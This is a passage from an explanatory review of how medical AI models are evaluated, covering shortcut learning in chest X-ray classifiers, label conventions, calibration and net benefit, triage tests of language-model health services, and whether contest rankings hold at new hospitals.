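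COVID-19 models may have similar problems. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, could still do so on images from other hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the external one, it can raise a model's external score even if the model detects no sign of disease. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19. They measured the half of the performance that disappeared in Spain, but they inferred how much of the other half came from shortcuts.

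### Do newer models still recognise the source?

Rafferty and Rajan (2025) report in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* that a classifier could tell four large public datasets apart with near-perfect accuracy. They also trained seven network designs on each dataset and tested them on the others. Averaged over six labels, the seven models trained on NIH images had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.92 on the NIH test set but 0.48 to 0.54 on CheXpert.

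Shortcuts probably don't fully explain scores so close to chance. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) also trained on NIH labels and tested on CheXpert, using a smaller network, and got AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88. The two studies processed the images and matched the labels differently, which may explain much of the difference in scores.

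Bouaziz and colleagues also examined models trained on X-rays together with their reports. A simple classifier could still use the models' internal features to recover information about where images came from. The dataset did not name the hospitals, so the researchers used labels based on how its files were organised, which may not correspond to hospitals. The method that removed the most source information also reduced the models' usefulness the most. The models may have relied on that information, or the method may have removed signs of disease along with it.

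A model can contain information about the source without using it in its diagnoses, so the recent studies show only that a shortcut is still possible. Researchers need experiments such as swapping the markers or changing the prevalence to show that a model uses the shortcut.

### Learning the labeller instead of the disease

Labels can also differ between datasets even when the images do not. Software generated the labels for the hundreds of thousands of images in the main chest X-ray datasets from reports that radiologists had written during normal care.

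| Dataset | Source of the images | Software that made the labels | Treatment of uncertain findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | CheXpert labeller | Keeps "uncertain" as a separate label |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | CheXpert labeller | Same labeller |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center | NegBio | Often reduced to yes or no |

Datasets also differ in their categories. *CheXpert* (2019), which introduced the Stanford dataset, uses the label "pneumonia" for images that suggest an infection, although doctors need more than an X-ray to diagnose pneumonia. To compare datasets, Rafferty and Rajan had to treat CheXpert's "lung lesion" and the NIH's "mass" and "nodule" as the same category.

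Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports say that a patient has pneumonia, 100 say that it is possible and 800 rule it out. The possible cases are labeled positive in dataset L and negative in dataset S. A model that has learned L's convention perfectly flags all 200 patients with definite or possible pneumonia and has an F1 of 1.0 on L. Only half of those patients are labeled positive in S, so its F1 there falls to 0.67. The patients and the model's ability to read images are the same in both cases, and a doctor might well prefer the model that flags possible cases.

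The pneumonia study also had this problem. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues counted a finding as positive if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, which was a looser rule than the ones used to label the other two datasets. The looser rule and Mount Sinai's sicker patients may each account for part of its 34.2% prevalence. A model that recognised an image as coming from Mount Sinai could therefore raise its score by predicting positive more readily, in line with the looser labels.

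Mistakes in the labels are more dangerous than differences in convention. In a MIMIC-CXR example shown by Rafferty and Rajan, the report on a lymphoma patient with a fever found no sign of pneumonia, but the labeller marked the image as positive for it. If the labeller often makes this error, a model can raise its score by learning what patients look like when doctors are checking them for pneumonia. For example, it might respond to a chemotherapy port, which this patient had. Varoquaux and Cheplygina describe the opposite error, in which a follow-up report doesn't repeat a known finding and the software records it as absent.

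Labels can also reflect what radiologists consider worth writing down. In MURA, a set of X-rays of arms and hands labelled normal or abnormal, a radiologist found that 92% of fractures were labelled abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease were. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave minor findings out of their reports. A model that correctly flagged the cases mislabelled as normal would lose points, because the test labels come from the same process as the training labels.

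Someone has to look at the images to find such errors. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, reviewed about 700 images from the NIH dataset and MURA, and urged dataset makers to review their own images and publish their labelling rules. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated its main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung. The outlines confirm that the condition is visible, but not whether the patient had already been treated.

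### Equal scores, different models

Several combinations of features can predict the labels equally well. One model might rely on the lungs, another on the scanner and a third on both, and we could not distinguish them by their benchmark scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score the same on held-out data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. The paper showed that changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the model's starting parameters, could be enough to produce such differences.

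DeGrave says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers often publish instructions for building a model instead of the model itself, and that the same instructions can produce different models because training involves randomness.

Rafferty and Rajan found that four networks trained on MIMIC-CXR scored nearly the same on its test set, but that two of them failed on PadChest, a Spanish dataset.

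| Network | AUROC on MIMIC-CXR | AUROC on PadChest |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet50 | 0.873 | 0.841 |
| ResNet101 | 0.872 | 0.860 |
| ResNeXt101 | 0.875 | 0.485 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.879 | 0.490 |

The four networks differ in design, and the researchers trained each with a single random seed, so another seed might have changed which ones failed. A developer choosing among them by MIMIC-CXR score would have picked DenseNet161, which led the next best by 0.004.

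### When further tuning does harm

Tuning a model on a benchmark can improve its performance at other hospitals even when the model relies on a shortcut, because tuning usually strengthens useful features too and the shortcut may partly work elsewhere. Performance at another hospital starts to get worse when the remaining benchmark gains come from features whose link to the disease is weaker, absent or reversed there.

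A simple model makes the condition exact. Suppose a classifier adds two measurements from each image, a real sign of disease and a shortcut, and gives the shortcut a weight w relative to the sign. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 in patients with and without the disease. At every hospital, the real sign is on average 1 standard deviation higher in patients with the disease. The shortcut is k standard deviations higher, and k varies between hospitals. The classifier's AUROC is then

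Φ((1 + wk) / √(2(1 + w²))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The AUROC is highest when w equals k, so the best weight for the shortcut depends on how well it works at that hospital. The table takes k to be 1 on the benchmark and 0.3 at another hospital.

| Weight on the shortcut (w) | Benchmark AUROC | AUROC at the other hospital |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
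| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.3 improves the classifier both on the benchmark and at the other hospital. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 continues to improve the benchmark score but worsens performance at the other hospital. If the shortcut has no link to the disease there, or a reversed one, performance there worsens from the first increase. For a chest drain, k differs between treated and untreated patients, so the harm can occur within a single hospital.

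The benchmark score keeps rising until the weight reaches 1, so a developer who sees only that score cannot tell when to stop increasing the weight.

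## Which clinical properties can a headline metric miss?

A model can keep its benchmark score at a new hospital and still serve patients worse there. AUROC depends only on the order of a model's scores, so it doesn't measure how the model performs at the threshold where doctors act or whether its probabilities match the actual risk. An average also doesn't show which patients the errors affect or how serious they are.

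### A threshold that no longer fits

Suppose a model gives every patient a score, and doctors follow up anyone who scores above 1.5. Scores average 0 in healthy patients and 2 in sick ones, and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The AUROC is 0.92. Then the hospital buys a scanner that produces slightly brighter images, which adds 0.8 to every score. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.92, but many more healthy patients now score above 1.5.

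The table shows results for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are sick. The last column is for a scanner that lowers every score by 0.8 instead.

| | Old scanner | New scanner adds 0.8 | New scanner subtracts 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 90% | 38% |
| Specificity | 93% | 76% | 99% |
| Sick patients missed | 15 | 5 | 31 |
| False alarms | 63 | 230 | 10 |
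| Accuracy | 92% | 77% | 96% |

Staff would probably notice 230 false alarms. The opposite shift is harder to spot, because false alarms almost disappear and accuracy rises to 96%, even though the model misses twice as many sick patients. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 19 to one, so accuracy mostly measures how well the model classifies healthy patients.

Moving the threshold by 0.8 would completely fix either problem, but the hospital would first have to detect the shift, which it can't do from the AUROC.

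### Net benefit

The brighter scanner also helps some patients. It leads doctors to 11 more sick people, at the cost of 166 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. Net benefit, a measure that Vickers and colleagues introduced in 2006, puts both on one scale. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the formula as

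net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and p is the probability of disease at which a doctor would act. A doctor who acts at 12.5% accepts seven false alarms for each sick patient found, because seven in eight patients at that probability are healthy. Each false alarm therefore counts one seventh as much as a true positive.

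In the example, 12.5% is the probability of disease for a patient who scores exactly 1.5 on the old scanner. With that scanner, the net benefit per 1,000 patients is 34.6 − 63.5/7, or 25.5, which is equivalent to finding 25.5 sick patients with no false alarms. With the brighter scanner, the net benefit is 45.2 − 229.9/7, or 12.3, so the hospital has lost about half the model's benefit with no change in AUROC.

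A model with a lower AUROC could now be more useful. If it gave sick patients an average score of 1.5 instead of 2, its AUROC would be 0.86, but with a suitable threshold of 1.4 its net benefit would be 16. AUROC would rank the two models in the wrong order for this hospital, much as a sepsis contest produced different rankings by AUROC and by clinical utility.

Doctors may disagree about the threshold probability, p. Those who would accept more than about 16 false alarms for each extra case found would be better off with the brighter scanner. A decision curve so plots net benefit over a range of p. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference".

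The curve should also be compared with simple policies such as treating everyone or no one. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had a net benefit of 0.4427 at its 10% threshold, compared with 0.4283 for treating all 894 women as high-risk. The gain of 0.0144 is equivalent to finding about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women, and it can't be calculated from the model's AUROC of 0.91.

According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, few studies in that field report net benefit. One that did report it, a comparison on a large national database, found that machine learning had only a modest advantage over the established risk score.

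### Calibration at a new hospital

Calibration can fail when disease prevalence changes, even if the scanner stays the same. In the example, where 5% of patients are sick, a score of 1.5 means a 12.5% chance of disease. At a hospital where 20% are sick, the same score means a chance of about 40%. A model that outputs 12.5% for that score at both hospitals has the same AUROC at both but badly understates the risk at the second.

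In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured calibration across two hospitals. They trained two standard networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 CheXpert images to detect pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), then tested both on images from MIMIC-CXR. The AUROC fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.

These drops are imprecise because the CheXpert test set had only 202 images, about seven of them with a pneumothorax. The researchers had also used those images to choose the best version of each network, so the CheXpert scores are probably a little too high. DenseNet led for pneumothorax on CheXpert and ResNet led on MIMIC-CXR, but the confidence intervals overlap on both datasets.

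AUROC alone can miss changes in calibration. ResNet's AUROC fell by almost eight points for both pneumothorax and effusion. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, fell from 0.080 to 0.022 for pneumothorax but rose from 0.100 to 0.181 for effusion.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a common correction, temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each prediction, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant T and converts the result back to a probability. Developers choose the T that best fits the labels in a validation set. T is above 1 if the model is overconfident, which moves every probability towards 50%, and below 1 if it is underconfident, which moves the probabilities towards 0% or 100%. At a T of 0.746, for example, a prediction of 80% becomes 87%, and 20% becomes 13%. The AUROC stays the same because temperature scaling doesn't change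 how the model ranks patients.

On CheXpert, the best values of T were between 0.746 and 0.820. The researchers applied them unchanged to MIMIC-CXR.

| Network and condition | AUROC, CheXpert | AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | Calibration error on MIMIC-CXR, before and after scaling | Confidence in wrong predictions on MIMIC-CXR, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.022, 0.028 | 0.833, 0.864 |
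| ResNet, effusion | 0.932 | 0.855 | 0.181, 0.181 | 0.721, 0.764 |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.049, 0.046 | 0.791, 0.819 |
| DenseNet, effusion | 0.926 | 0.853 | 0.100, 0.105 | 0.702, 0.741 |

Confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four cases because a temperature (T) below 1 moves every probability away from 50% without moving any across it. The network therefore makes the same mistakes with more confidence. Confidence in correct predictions rises too, and both effects would also occur on CheXpert images.

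Calibration error at the second hospital hardly changed, which is the more informative result. A correction that suited CheXpert made the networks more confident in their mistakes there.

Language models can also state their confidence in words, but this may be no more helpful. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' 1,665 confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots classified as less urgent.

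### Subgroups

Average accuracy weights each group of patients by its share of the test set. Suppose a model is right for 92% of patients in a group of 900 and 65% in a group of 100, or 89.3% overall. A new version is right for 94% and 55%, or 90.1% overall. The new version would rank higher on a leaderboard even though its accuracy in the smaller group fell by ten percentage points.

AUROC can hide a threshold problem in the same way. Suppose that the hospital in the first example uses the brighter scanner for only a tenth of its patients, and that sick and healthy patients are equally likely to get it. The overall AUROC falls from 0.921 to 0.916, a drop few people would investigate. But a healthy patient's chance of a false alarm is 24% on the brighter scanner and 7% on the old one.

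Separate scores for each group would reveal both problems, provided the developers know which groups to check. The missing chest drains and subtle fractures in earlier examples were found only because someone had labelled them. Varoquaux and Cheplygina note that medical-imaging papers do not always report even basic information such as patients' demographics. Scores for small groups are also noisy. With 100 patients and an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is almost five percentage points.

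### Where the errors fall

Errors also differ in how much harm they do, but accuracy gives them all the same weight. In triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care), sending a person with a sore throat to a doctor wastes some time, while telling a person with a failing airway to wait until tomorrow may be fatal.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They collected 960 responses by running each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had already given the patient an opinion.

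Three physicians set the correct level of urgency. Half the vignettes had a single right answer, and these are the results for them:

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | n/a | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% | 52% | n/a |
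| All | 480 | 66% | 9% | 25% |

The supplementary tables give an overall accuracy of 66%, but a test with only the two middle levels would have given 84%. The service under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Readers who saw only an overall under-triage rate of 9% would have had little reason to suspect this.

However, the 64 emergency responses behind the 52% came from only four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the service made no such errors. Combining the two sets gives 17%, but that is no better an estimate for emergencies in general, because the researchers chose the six conditions by hand.

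A system can also get a perfect triage score while showing crisis information inconsistently. In one vignette, a patient had suicidal thoughts, and either of the two most urgent triage levels counted as correct. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in all 32 responses, so all were scored as correct. But a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to the version without test results and in none of the 16 responses to the version with normal results.

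The test provided little information about subgroups. Among the urgent and emergency cases, the service under-triaged 17.0% of the Black patients and 14.3% of the white patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculate that the data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

### OpenAI's reply and later tests

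OpenAI disputed the study's design. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that the service is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test prompt required the service to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask something first.

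Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much that format mattered. They ran the basic version of each vignette twice on six newer models. They used the original prompt, then rewrote the vignettes as patients might phrase them and asked for an answer in free text or as a single letter. Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters. The table shows how often each system recommended the emergency department.

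| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original test | Newer models, original prompt | Newer models, free text | Newer models, patient's wording and one letter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
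| Under-triage rate | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The free-text counts come from the first judge, and the 50% combines both judges. Every free-text answer that a judge marked as under-triage advised same-day care. Many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a ketone test was high. The judges had instructions to score only the main recommendation, so they assigned these answers to the 24–48 hour level.

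The format can change the measured rate by more than 30 points. But the models wrote a new answer for each format, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. They also didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. On the basic versions alone, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies, not far from the newer models' 17%.

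The correct answer for asthma is also in dispute. Ramaswamy and colleagues based it on published guidelines and argue that no experienced clinician would delay such a case. The clinician who audited the retest did not think the patient clearly needed the emergency department. Without the asthma vignettes, the original under-triage rate would be 5 of 32, or 16%.

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) suggest that much of ChatGPT Health's triage error came from a badly placed threshold for sending patients to emergency care. They asked GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powers ChatGPT Health, and several stronger models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care, and in a separate query asked what the patient should do. The probabilities ranked the cases well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, but ChatGPT Health had sent only 48% of the emergencies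 to the emergency department, along with about 10% of the other patients.

The researchers then told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it referred rose by about half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. A lower threshold would normally add false alarms, so this result counts against the threshold being the whole explanation. Yamin and colleagues accept that the threshold explains only part of the gap, and suggest that the service may not have applied one consistent rule. Their AUROCs are also based on the same four emergency vignettes, although the values remained at 0.88 to 0.94 in a larger set that included borderline cases.

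Newer systems make fewer of these errors, but an average can still understate them. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on respiratory cases:

| Model | Under-triage, all 150 responses | Under-triage, 50 high-risk responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% |

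OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone needs urgent care. Physicians who reviewed its answers found fewer missed warning signs or referrals than in answers by older models or other physicians. The announcement does not rerun the triage test. It gives an aggregate of several health evaluations, including rubric scores, in which points for thoroughness can offset a missed emergency.

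The mix of cases also affects how to interpret a high score. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* found an accuracy of 89% across six models, but half its vignettes were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. The models had trouble distinguishing patients who needed a routine appointment from those who could stay at home.

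### Rankings that depend on the metric

In segmentation contests, the choice of metric can decide the winner. Maier-Hein and colleagues, cited by Varoquaux and Cheplygina, reviewed 150 contests and found that rankings were sensitive even to the choice between variants of the same metric.

The Hausdorff distance, for example, is the largest distance from any point on either the model's outline or the expert's to the nearest point on the other. Suppose model X traces an organ to within 1 mm but also marks a stray speck 40 mm away, while model Y is off by 3 mm all the way around. Y scores better, at 3 mm to X's 40 mm. A common variant ignores the most distant 5% of points. If that excludes the speck, X scores better, at 1 mm to Y's 3 mm.

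How organisers combine scores across scans can also affect which model ranks first. If model X has Dice scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30 on three scans and model Y has 0.85 on each, Y has the higher average but X scores higher on two of the three.

A serious error can also barely lower the Dice score. Suppose a patient has one tumour that fills 10,000 voxels (the small cubes that make up a 3D scan) and another that fills 100. A model that outlines the first perfectly and misses the second has a Dice score of 0.995. A model that finds both but draws slightly loose outlines would score lower, although a surgeon would almost certainly prefer it.

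## Do the best-scoring models stay best at a new hospital?

If every model's score dropped by the same amount at a new hospital, the top-scoring model would still be the best choice. Several contests provide data to check whether the ranking holds, because their organisers also scored the entries on patients from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

### The 2019 sepsis contest

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and patients who get antibiotics late are more likely to die. In 2019 the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, a yearly data-analysis contest, asked teams to predict sepsis hours before it began. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest. The organisers published the records of 40,336 intensive-care patients from two US hospital systems, Beth Israel Deaconess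 (A) and Emory (B). They withheld the records of another 24,819 patients from A, B and an unnamed third system (C).

For every hour of a patient's stay, an algorithm either raised an alarm or didn't, using up to 40 variables such as heart rate and laboratory results. The organisers devised a utility score that rewarded helpful alarms. An alarm earned points from 12 hours before the onset of sepsis until 3 hours after it, and earned the most at 6 hours before. The penalty for not raising an alarm grew from 6 hours before onset, and each hour of false alarm carried a small penalty. A perfect algorithm would score 1, and one that never raised an alarm would score 0.

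In the main phase, each team could have up to ten entries scored on hidden patients from A. The organisers then ran each team's chosen entry once on the hidden patients from all three systems. They also disqualified some supposedly separate teams for working together, after noticing that several entries had identical scores. In all, 88 teams submitted entries that could be scored.

| Hospital systems compared | Rank correlation by AUROC | Rank correlation by utility |
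|---|---:|---:|
| A and B | 0.973 | 0.949 |
| A and C | 0.938 | −0.033 |
| B and C | 0.947 | 0.013 |

Teams with a high AUROC at A also tended to have a high AUROC at C, but a team's utility rank at A gave no information about its utility rank at C. The utility order did not reverse, since two unrelated rankings of this many teams could easily have a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2 by chance.

Adaptive overfitting doesn't explain the result. Teams got feedback only on patients from hospital A, so if they had tuned their entries to those patients, the rankings at hospitals A and B should have differed too.

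Reyna and colleagues suggest, for example, that some algorithms had learned how a particular hospital collects its data. That could explain why scores were generally much lower at C. But if it had affected some teams much more than others, we would expect the AUROC ranking to change too, and it barely did.

The thresholds are a more likely cause. Utility depends on them but AUROC does not, and teams had only A and B to choose them on. As with the brighter scanner, a shift in the scores at C could have changed the alarms without changing the order of the patients. The correlation between teams' AUROC and utility ranks was only 0.054 at C, compared with 0.791 at A and 0.839 at B.

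For example, suppose two algorithms, X and Y, each decide once per patient whether to raise an alarm for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis. A timely alarm adds 8 points and a false alarm subtracts 2. At hospital C, a difference in laboratory equipment raises all of X's risk scores but doesn't affect Y's.

| | X at A | X at C | Y at A | Y at C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
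| Sepsis cases caught, of 50 | 30 | 43 | 26 | 26 |
| False alarms, of 950 | 48 | 190 | 48 | 48 |
| Points | 144 | −36 | 112 | 112 |

X has the higher AUROC at both hospitals, but at C its alarms are worse than no alarms at all.

The timing of doctors' orders could also have changed the ranking, because the contest dated the onset of sepsis partly by when doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. If doctors at C tended to order them earlier or later in the illness, the period in which an alarm earned points would have moved too. Resetting each algorithm's threshold on a sample of patients from C would help separate the two explanations. If the utility ranking then matched the one at A, the thresholds caused the difference.

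The high AUROC correlations also don't guarantee that the winner at A would win at C. They include every team, and it is easier to tell a good entry from a poor one than to rank the best ones. If the AUROCs were roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.94 across all the teams would correspond to only about 0.75 among the top tenth.

### The mammography contest

The opposite happened in a contest on breast cancer screening, where the ranking held but the scores eventually fell. Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*. The contest, part of the long-running DREAM series of biomedical competitions, drew 126 teams. They had to predict from a mammogram whether a woman would be diagnosed with breast cancer within 12 months.

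The organisers took unusual care to prevent overfitting. The main dataset had 144,231 examinations from Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US health system. Contestants never saw the images; they submitted software, which the organisers trained and tested behind a firewall. Each team could have at most nine submissions scored on the public leaderboard.

The organisers then ran the top 20 methods on 166,578 examinations from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. The AUROC rankings in Washington and Sweden had a correlation of 0.98, and the same method came first in both. The methods varied widely in quality, which makes the high correlation less impressive. The best of the 31 final entries had an AUROC of about 0.86, but the median was 0.61, so the top 20 included some that were not much better than guessing.

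After the contest, eight leading teams refined their algorithms together, and the organisers combined these into an ensemble, a model that makes a weighted combination of other models' predictions. Its AUROC was 0.895 in Washington and 0.923 in Sweden. Schaffter and colleagues concluded that the agreement between two such different screening programmes was evidence that their findings generalise.

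Hsu, Hippe and colleagues (2022) then tested the ensemble at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation*. On 37,317 examinations, weighted to represent all 121,753 in the cohort, its AUROC fell to 0.852.

| | Washington | Sweden | UCLA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC, best single model | 0.858 | 0.903 | 0.828 |
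| AUROC, ensemble | 0.895 | 0.923 | 0.852 |
| AUROC, ensemble plus radiologist's opinion | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.935 |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 85.9% | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Radiologists' specificity | 90.5% | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Ensemble's specificity at the same sensitivity | 76.1% | 92.5% | 69.7% |

At the radiologists' specificity of 93.0%, the ensemble found 54.7% of the cancers at UCLA and the radiologists found 82.6%. The move doesn't explain all of this gap, since the ensemble had also done worse than radiologists in Washington and Sweden. The comparison also somewhat favours the radiologists. A woman they recall gets further tests, but a cancer that only the software flags may go undiagnosed for more than a year and count as a false alarm.

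The ensemble did perform worse after the move, though. Its specificity was six points lower at UCLA than in Washington, even though the UCLA comparison used a lower sensitivity, which normally allows a higher specificity. Thresholds can't explain the drop, because Hsu and colleagues chose them on the UCLA data to match the radiologists. The UCLA patients also weren't clearly harder for people to diagnose, since radiologists there missed slightly more cancers than those in Washington but recalled fewer healthy women.

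Hsu and colleagues point to differences in the patients. The women in the Washington and Swedish datasets were mostly white, and teams had usually trained on public data that included no women with a history of breast cancer. Scars from earlier surgery can look like a tumour on a mammogram. Among women with a history of breast cancer, even the version of the ensemble that included the radiologist's opinion had a sensitivity of only 59.6%, compared with 85.0% for the radiologist alone. That version's overall AUROC had fallen by less than 0.01, so anyone who looked only at the combined score would have missed most of the software's decline.

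The ensemble still beat every individual model at UCLA, so a hospital there would have been right to pick it over its components, but should not have expected the same performance as in Sweden.

### What one successful external test can establish

The Swedish result may have been so good partly because Swedish women went longer between screenings, which Schaffter and colleagues think made their cancers easier to detect. Easier cases can hide a real drop in performance, so a higher external score doesn't prove that a model performs as well on comparable patients.

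A model that succeeds at one new hospital may also still fail at many others. Suppose we test a model at n hospitals chosen at random and it performs acceptably at all of them. The upper 95% confidence limit on the share of hospitals where it would fail is then 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 95% after one success, 45% after five, and 26% after ten. But researchers seldom choose hospitals at random. They use the ones that will share data, which may resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.

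### Autism and arthritis

The best models also did worse at a new site in a contest on detecting autism from brain scans. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) report in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* that the best submissions had an AUROC of about 0.80 on the private test set but 0.72 on scans from another site, which became available after the contest closed. Some of this drop is probably due to the winner's curse.

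Ubaida and colleagues also ran their own comparison on 871 people scanned at 17 sites, testing models at each site after training them on data from the other 16. A graph neural network, which represents the brain as a web of connected regions, had an AUROC of 0.648. A support vector machine, a much older classifier, had an AUROC of 0.679 and did better at 13 of the 17 sites, although the confidence interval for the difference in AUROC just included zero. Recent papers on graph models often report AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.80, but few test on a site left out of training.

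Small choices in the evaluation could change how the models rank. Many studies use scans from every site, including the test site, to correct for differences between scanners. When Ubaida and colleagues did this, the AUROC of a third model type, a random forest, rose by 0.031, while the graph network's hardly changed. They note that gains of this size are larger than the differences papers in this field usually report between network designs.

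The rheumatoid arthritis contest is more encouraging. *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Develop Machine Learning Models* (Sun, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which teams built software to measure joint damage on X-rays of hands and feet. The organisers ranked teams separately on overall damage, joint narrowing and bone erosion. Thirteen teams reached the final, which used 188 sets of images. The organisers then ran the same software on 50 lower-quality sets from a different clinical trial.

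The concordance index used to compare the rankings is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order. It is 1 if the order is identical, 0.5 if it is random and 0 if it is reversed. The index was 0.71 for overall damage, 0.78 for narrowing and 0.82 for erosion. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, so about 23 pairs switched order for overall damage and 14 for erosion.

The software that ranked first overall on the new images had not been among the top two in the contest, and the software that measured narrowing best had not been among the top three. With 50 sets of images, some of these changes are probably luck. But the organisers had checked the original winners by repeatedly resampling the final test set and found no ties for first place, though resampling can't show what happens when the images come from a different source.

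### Two chest X-ray studies that disagree

Researchers have also compared rankings outside contests by training several networks on one public dataset and testing them on others. Two recent studies that did this got very different results.

In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) tested DINOv3, Meta's method for pretraining image networks on unlabelled pictures. They started two network designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, from weights pretrained with DINOv3, with its predecessor DINOv2, or on ImageNet, an older collection of labelled photographs. They then trained each network on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR in Boston and tested it on CheXpert, from Stanford, and on the NIH images. The table shows the CheXpert results at the higher of two image resolutions.

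| Design and starting point | AUROC on MIMIC-CXR | AUROC on CheXpert |
|---|---:|---:|
| ConvNeXt, DINOv3 | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| ViT, DINOv3 | 0.830 | 0.806 |
| ViT, DINOv2 | 0.828 | 0.801 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 0.825 | 0.798 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.820 | 0.797 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns and on the NIH images. Across both datasets and both resolutions, the AUROCs fell by only 0.009 to 0.027. At the lower resolution, only two models changed places, and their scores were nearly equal.

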